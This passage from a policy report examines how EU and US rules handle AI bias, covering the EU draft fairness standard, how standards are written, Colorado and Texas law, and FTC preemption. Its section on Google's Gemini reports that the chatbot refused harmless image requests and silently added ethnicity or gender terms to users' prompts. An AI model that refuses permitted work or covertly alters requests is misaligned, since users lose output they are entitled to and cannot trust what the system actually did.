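| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants recommended | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants recommended | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive parity | Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool is fair by two of the measures and unfair by the other two. Better predictions would help, but even a tool that recommended exactly the 50 and the 20 qualified people would fail demographic parity, though it would be fair by every other measure. Real tools make mistakes, so a provider has to decide which inequality is most acceptable. According to the draft standard, no system can do best on all the measures at once.

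Requiring providers to fix tolerances in advance is a safeguard, because a provider that had already seen its results could otherwise choose a limit that those results meet. The draft also puts the burden on the provider to show that its system is acceptable, which matters a lot when the test includes few people from a group.

Suppose a provider will tolerate a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the shares of qualified men and qualified women its tool recommends. It tests 50 of each, and the tool recommends 40 of the men and 38 of the women. The measured gap is four points, but in such a small test the true gap could plausibly be 20. The provider would pass if it only had to show no clear evidence of bias, but not if it had to show that the gap was below 10 points. With 500 of each and the same percentages, the true gap would probably be at most nine points, so the provider would pass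 under either rule.

This approach gives companies a reason to include more people from small groups in their test data. For ethnic groups, that means processing more special category data. A provider could argue that the standard makes this processing strictly necessary, but would still have to satisfy the other conditions of Article 4a.

The weakness is that the provider also sets the tolerance. If it had chosen 25 points, the test with 50 men and 50 women would have been enough. An authority could reject the justification for such a generous limit, but only if it read the bias profile.

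### Who sees the bias profile

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need an outside assessor. A provider can also conclude that a system used for one of the listed purposes does not pose a significant risk and so is not high-risk. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

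Job applicants have no right to know in advance which measure of fairness a provider chose or how much bias it accepted. Napolitano points out that discrimination is often discovered only because someone outside the company looks for it. The campaign group Global Witness, for example, investigated who saw job advertisements on Facebook in France. Women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs and 6% for mechanics' jobs, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex.

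France's equality regulator found this discriminatory in October 2025, as the Dutch human rights institute had in a similar case. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It argued that its algorithms look for the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine.

A bias profile for such a system could have stated that the company had chosen to maximise interest. The profile would have given the regulator a better starting point, but the public would not have seen it. The draft standard requires tests of data and outputs but only recommends testing outcomes in the real world. A CV tool might pass the required tests and still harm women if recruiters ignore its recommendations more often when the candidate is female.

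A short public version of each bias profile would be a sensible improvement. It could give the chosen measure, the tolerance and the results by group without revealing trade secrets or personal data. Providers may worry that publication would invite lawsuits, but rejected applicants currently have little way of knowing whether they have a case.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to develop AI standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. When a draft is ready, those bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and members of the public can comment through them. Another 17 partner organisations can also comment on drafts, including the trade union body ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

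Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees the writing of the AI Act's standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee writing them. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

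In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cites a survey of JTC 21 that began in March 2025. The survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This does not refute the complaint, because the four categories are very different and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The reply does not give a separate figure for civil society, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission acknowledges that it has no official statistics on the matter.

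A headcount would not measure influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, while organisations that represent the public say the process is too long and costly for them to take part easily. The Commission helps fund some of these organisations' participation, paying an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. These sums cover work on all standards, not just those for AI.

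Groups from outside industry hold some of the important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the group writing the standards on risk and quality management. ETUC leads a group that tries to widen participation, and ANEC has experts in every working group. This is probably an improvement on the Commission's 2022 workshop on data quality, where civil society had very little presence.

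### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The dispute over transparency is partly about when a standard becomes law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process by which experts write them should therefore be open too.

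The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Their code of conduct bars participants from revealing, without consent, who said what at a meeting, and even the Commission's officials can see only which national body appointed each expert.

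The legal distinction is reasonable, but in practice the bias standard's drafters will have decided how much freedom to give providers before it becomes part of EU law. Public comment on the draft helps, but readers can't tell whether a company that sells hiring software proposed a particular clause.

The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against disclosing their involvement, since an expert could declare an employer or client and still take part.

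In an April 2026 letter, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for a meeting to find out whether the European Commission could legally require more openness (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She noted that the court had not said whether the public interest in finished standards also covers minutes and lists of participants.

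In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions, which it does not have to follow.

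### Whether engineers can settle a question about rights

*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) sets out the case for leaving such details to standards bodies. Legislators can't foresee every use of AI, and standards bodies have more technical expertise and can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Following a standard also gives companies legal certainty and makes it easier to work with partners outside Europe. Without one, each provider would have to guess what "sufficiently representative" means, and authorities in different countries might disagree.

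Davis and Schmidt doubt that the approach will work well for bias. Researchers and lawyers disagree about what bias is, and the answer depends on how people use the system. A standard could be too vague to help anyone or too rigid to suit the variety of AI systems and social values. Davis and Schmidt note that the European specification on unwanted bias and an earlier report on data quality both avoid addressing this disagreement directly.

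Critics also question whether a standards committee has the right to decide. Experts who decide alone are making a political choice nobody elected them to make, but they may never finish if they wait for companies, unions and equality groups to agree. In 2025 the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on fundamental rights, which may improve the standards but does not give the committee a democratic mandate.

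The October 2026 draft avoids much of this dilemma by prescribing a procedure and letting the provider choose the fairness measure. This is more flexible than a single rule for every system, and it should stop companies from ignoring bias. But the choice is political, and the provider has a financial interest in the outcome. Two companies could sell CV tools to the same employer, one built for equal opportunity and the other for predictive parity, and both could claim to meet the standard.

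Standards for particular uses would narrow that freedom without imposing one rule on every use. A recruitment standard could require every provider to report the share of qualified women and qualified men its tool recommends, while a medical standard could require the share of sick patients a tool misses in each group. Davis and Schmidt warn that covering many contexts would take extensive documentation, and JTC 21 is already short of experts. Legislators or equality bodies could at least choose the measures for the most common uses and leave the committee to decide how to calculate them.

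The Commission has to review the bias standard before citing it. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, let people verify compliance objectively, and avoid interpreting the law. An inspector can easily verify that a provider chose a measure and wrote down a tolerance. But under the checklist, the standard should not define how low the tolerance must be to prevent illegal discrimination, because that is a legal question.

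## The dispute in the United States over what counts as unbiased

Europe's draft standard lets each company choose its own measure of fairness. In the United States, the federal government considers some ways of correcting bias to be biased themselves, which has brought it into conflict with Colorado. The two sides also disagree about what an unbiased system should produce, which isn't obvious even when someone asks for pictures.

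### A hundred pictures of one occupation

Suppose 80% of an occupation's workers are women, and a user asks an image generator for 100 pictures of people in that occupation. An uncorrected model might return 95 pictures of women, since models can exaggerate patterns in their training pictures. The developer could adjust it to return 80 or 50. The last column of the table shows how often a picture would match the sex of a random worker.

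| Women in 100 pictures | What the choice assumes | Matches a random worker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Each picture should show the most typical worker | 80% |
| 95 (uncorrected) | Web pictures, and whatever the model makes of them, are a good enough guide | 77% |
| 80 | The pictures as a set should match the present workforce | 68% |
| 50 | Pictures should not suggest that the job belongs to one sex | 50% |

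Accuracy alone doesn't settle the choice, because it can be defined in different ways. In an occupation where 80% of workers are women, a generator that always draws a woman will most often match the gender of a worker picked at random. Drawing 80 women in every 100 pictures is best only if accuracy means matching the workforce as a whole. Somebody then has to decide which workforce to match, since the share of women may be 80% in one country and 60% in another, or lower among new recruits.

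Returning 50 would mislead someone who wanted to know who does the job, but it might suit a leaflet meant to attract men. An even split is also harder to define for race, because each group's share depends on how many groups the developer lists. The uncorrected 95 is the hardest to defend because nobody chose it for a reason, and its only advantage is that no company has imposed its own ideal.

### What went wrong with Gemini

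In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced inaccurate historical images because Google had pushed for diversity without regard to the request. When users asked for German soldiers of 1943, it generated images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also depicted America's founders as people of colour and popes as women, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people.

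The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again in August 2024 with a newer model, at first for paying users.

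Gemini's errors probably came from Google's correction for stereotypes rather than from the original training data. Photographs of German soldiers from 1943 overwhelmingly show white men, so a model that followed its data would have drawn them roughly accurately. Users reported that Gemini added words about ethnicity or gender to their requests before generating images. Uncorrected generators do exaggerate stereotypes, and Google was trying to fix that. But its correction ignored context, and an audit of the training pictures would not have caught this fault.

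### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a power company that required high-school diplomas for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote the concept into employment law in 1991.

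Suppose a hiring tool accepts 60 of 100 white applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants. The Black acceptance rate is 60% of the white rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures what the job requires, but can still lose if the employer refused an equally good alternative that would have harmed Black applicants less.

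The 1991 act also bans employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, or using different cut-offs on that basis. In the invented hiring example, the only rule that made no errors used a cut-off of 50 for one group and 40 for the other. If those were racial groups, an American employer could not lawfully use that rule.

### The federal orders and what agencies may buy

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and set a policy of ending disparate impact liability as far as possible. In December the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But a president can't repeal an act of Congress, so job applicants can still sue employers under the 1991 law.

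A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025 and covers only AI that the government buys. It cites pictures like Gemini's and objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Returning 50 women in the example would probably count as such manipulation. Reducing an uncorrected 95 to 80 is also manipulation, though it brings the pictures closer to the actual workforce.

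In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's main passage on diversity is about who works on AI risks, so NIST could delete it and keep the separate advice on managing harmful bias.

The White House budget office turned the July order into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Under the order's two principles, language models must be truthful when users want facts, and developers must not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies. They must ask each vendor for basic documents, such as a summary of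 the model or its data, and may ask for the results of bias tests. *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter from the Department of Energy, applies the rules to that department's purchases. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

The rules are mandatory only for language models. For image generators, agencies should use them as a guide to documentation where practicable, so the rules are weakest for the kind of tool that produced the Gemini pictures.

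The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal contracts, has proposed a stricter clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as an example of "ideological dogma", according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The June version drops that example but lists ways of introducing dogma, including the selection of training data (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). GSA took comments on this version until 3 August.

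Building any web-scale dataset involves choosing what to include, so a contractor would need to know which choices count as dogma. Google's blocklist for C4 removed a large share of the pages in African American English. If a developer dropped the blocklist, some people might see it as correcting an error and others as promoting diversity.

Under the June draft, the government could test a contractor's model at any time with its own benchmarks, which it would have to reveal only if it used the results against the contractor. Keeping the benchmarks secret stops developers from training on them, as it does in NIST's face recognition tests. But NIST has records of whose face is in each photograph, and there is no comparable record of the neutral answer to a question about affirmative action. A later administration could also change the questions without changing the clause.

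### The Federal Trade Commission and Colorado

In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state AI laws. The FTC published its answer, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), as a proposal in July 2026, and the comment period closed at the end of that month.

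Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies have led customers to expect that their systems are designed to give users what they ask for, as accurately as possible. A company that secretly steers the output towards another goal therefore deceives them, and wanting to comply with a state law is no defence. If a state law requires such deception, federal law overrides it. Ordinary mistakes by a model don't count as deception. A company can also protect itself by telling users what the model is designed to do, but an inconspicuous line in the terms of service may not be enough.

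The FTC's main example is Colorado, whose 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. The commission says that Colorado "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to advance the state's ideology (FTC, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* replies that the law did not expressly require ideological bias.

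That law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a much narrower replacement in May. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers must describe the categories of training data, as far as they know them, to the companies that use their tools. Those companies must tell people about the tool, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, let people correct wrong information about themselves, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

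The new law does not require bias testing or the use of representative data. Courts can hold a developer liable under existing discrimination law, but only if the customer used the tool as the developer intended. The law also exempts most health care providers from its main duties, so those duties might not apply to a hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of need. A rejected job applicant can ask what personal data the tool used, but the description of the training data goes to the employer.

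The FTC also objects to the replacement law, because a developer who fears liability for its customers' decisions might quietly alter its outputs. This is a weak reason to override the law, which doesn't require anyone to alter outputs. A developer that did so could satisfy both governments by telling its customers. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC might reply that such changes are hard to disclose fully. The courts would have to settle this, and may also have to decide what "accuracy" means. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands the word, and the example of the 100 pictures supports that criticism.

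Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay Colorado's law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, which pays for less than half a post. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation. The attorney general's office says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least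 a year's delay.

### Whether correcting bias is itself discrimination

Supporters of the federal view can cite New Haven, Connecticut, as a case where fear of liability for unequal results led a city to treat people by race. The city threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal disparate treatment.

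An AI developer could face the same pressure. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* summarises the FTC's concern that developers will distort accurate outputs to avoid statistically uneven results. In the census experiments described earlier, separate cut-offs almost closed the racial gap in predicted high incomes but reduced accuracy somewhat. A developer who uses such cut-offs also applies a contested idea of fairness to people who never agreed to it.

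The argument is much weaker when the data record the wrong thing. Predicting illness instead of cost in the hospital algorithm found more of the sick patients and reduced the racial gap. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the FTC's assumption that addressing bias makes a system less accurate, and the centre is right about the hospital algorithm. The centre urged the FTC to abandon the policy statement, as did civil rights groups in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026).

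A model trained on a lender's old records can continue redlining without anyone intending it, so leaving data untouched isn't neutral either. A rule that bans only disparate treatment would often miss this, because the model may never receive data on anyone's race.

Finding such faults also requires data on which group each person belongs to, which the researchers in the hospital study had. The federal orders don't stop private companies from running this kind of test, but weaker enforcement gives them less reason to. The EU lets companies process ethnic data for this purpose under strict conditions.

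The two sides could agree on more than it seems from their arguments. In the hospital case, the researchers used race to find the fault, then corrected it with a label that applied to everyone, which avoided different rules for different races. This approach won't work for every system, as the hiring example with its two cut-offs shows.

### Texas and the problem of one dataset for every state

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Amazon's recruitment tool would probably not have violated this ban, since there is no sign that its engineers wanted to exclude women. The state's attorney general can demand a description of the type of data used to train a system, but only in an investigation.

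The Texas law also gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's voluntary framework. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Changes to NIST's recommendations could therefore affect what a careful company in Texas checks.

A developer can probably sell systems trained on one dataset throughout the United States. Adjusting their outputs without telling anyone is riskier. More accurate labels are easy to defend under any of these rules, as are extra examples of people the system serves badly, if they reduce errors. The developer can keep race and sex out of the model's inputs and hold them in a separate test set. Where the right target is a matter of opinion, as with the 100 pictures, the developer could state the default clearly and let the user choose.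 The federal purchasing rules allow judgements that users can readily see, and prominent disclosure is acceptable under the FTC's proposal.

Under GSA's June draft, a federal contractor would also have to report, within 30 days after winning a contract, any change made to comply with rules from outside the federal government, including those of Colorado or the EU.

In the United States, as in Europe, fear of lawsuits gives a cautious company a reason not to test for bias. If a developer finds a racial gap in its hiring tool and does nothing, a Black applicant could sue for disparate impact. If it closes the gap with a separate cut-off for Black applicants, a white applicant could sue for disparate treatment.
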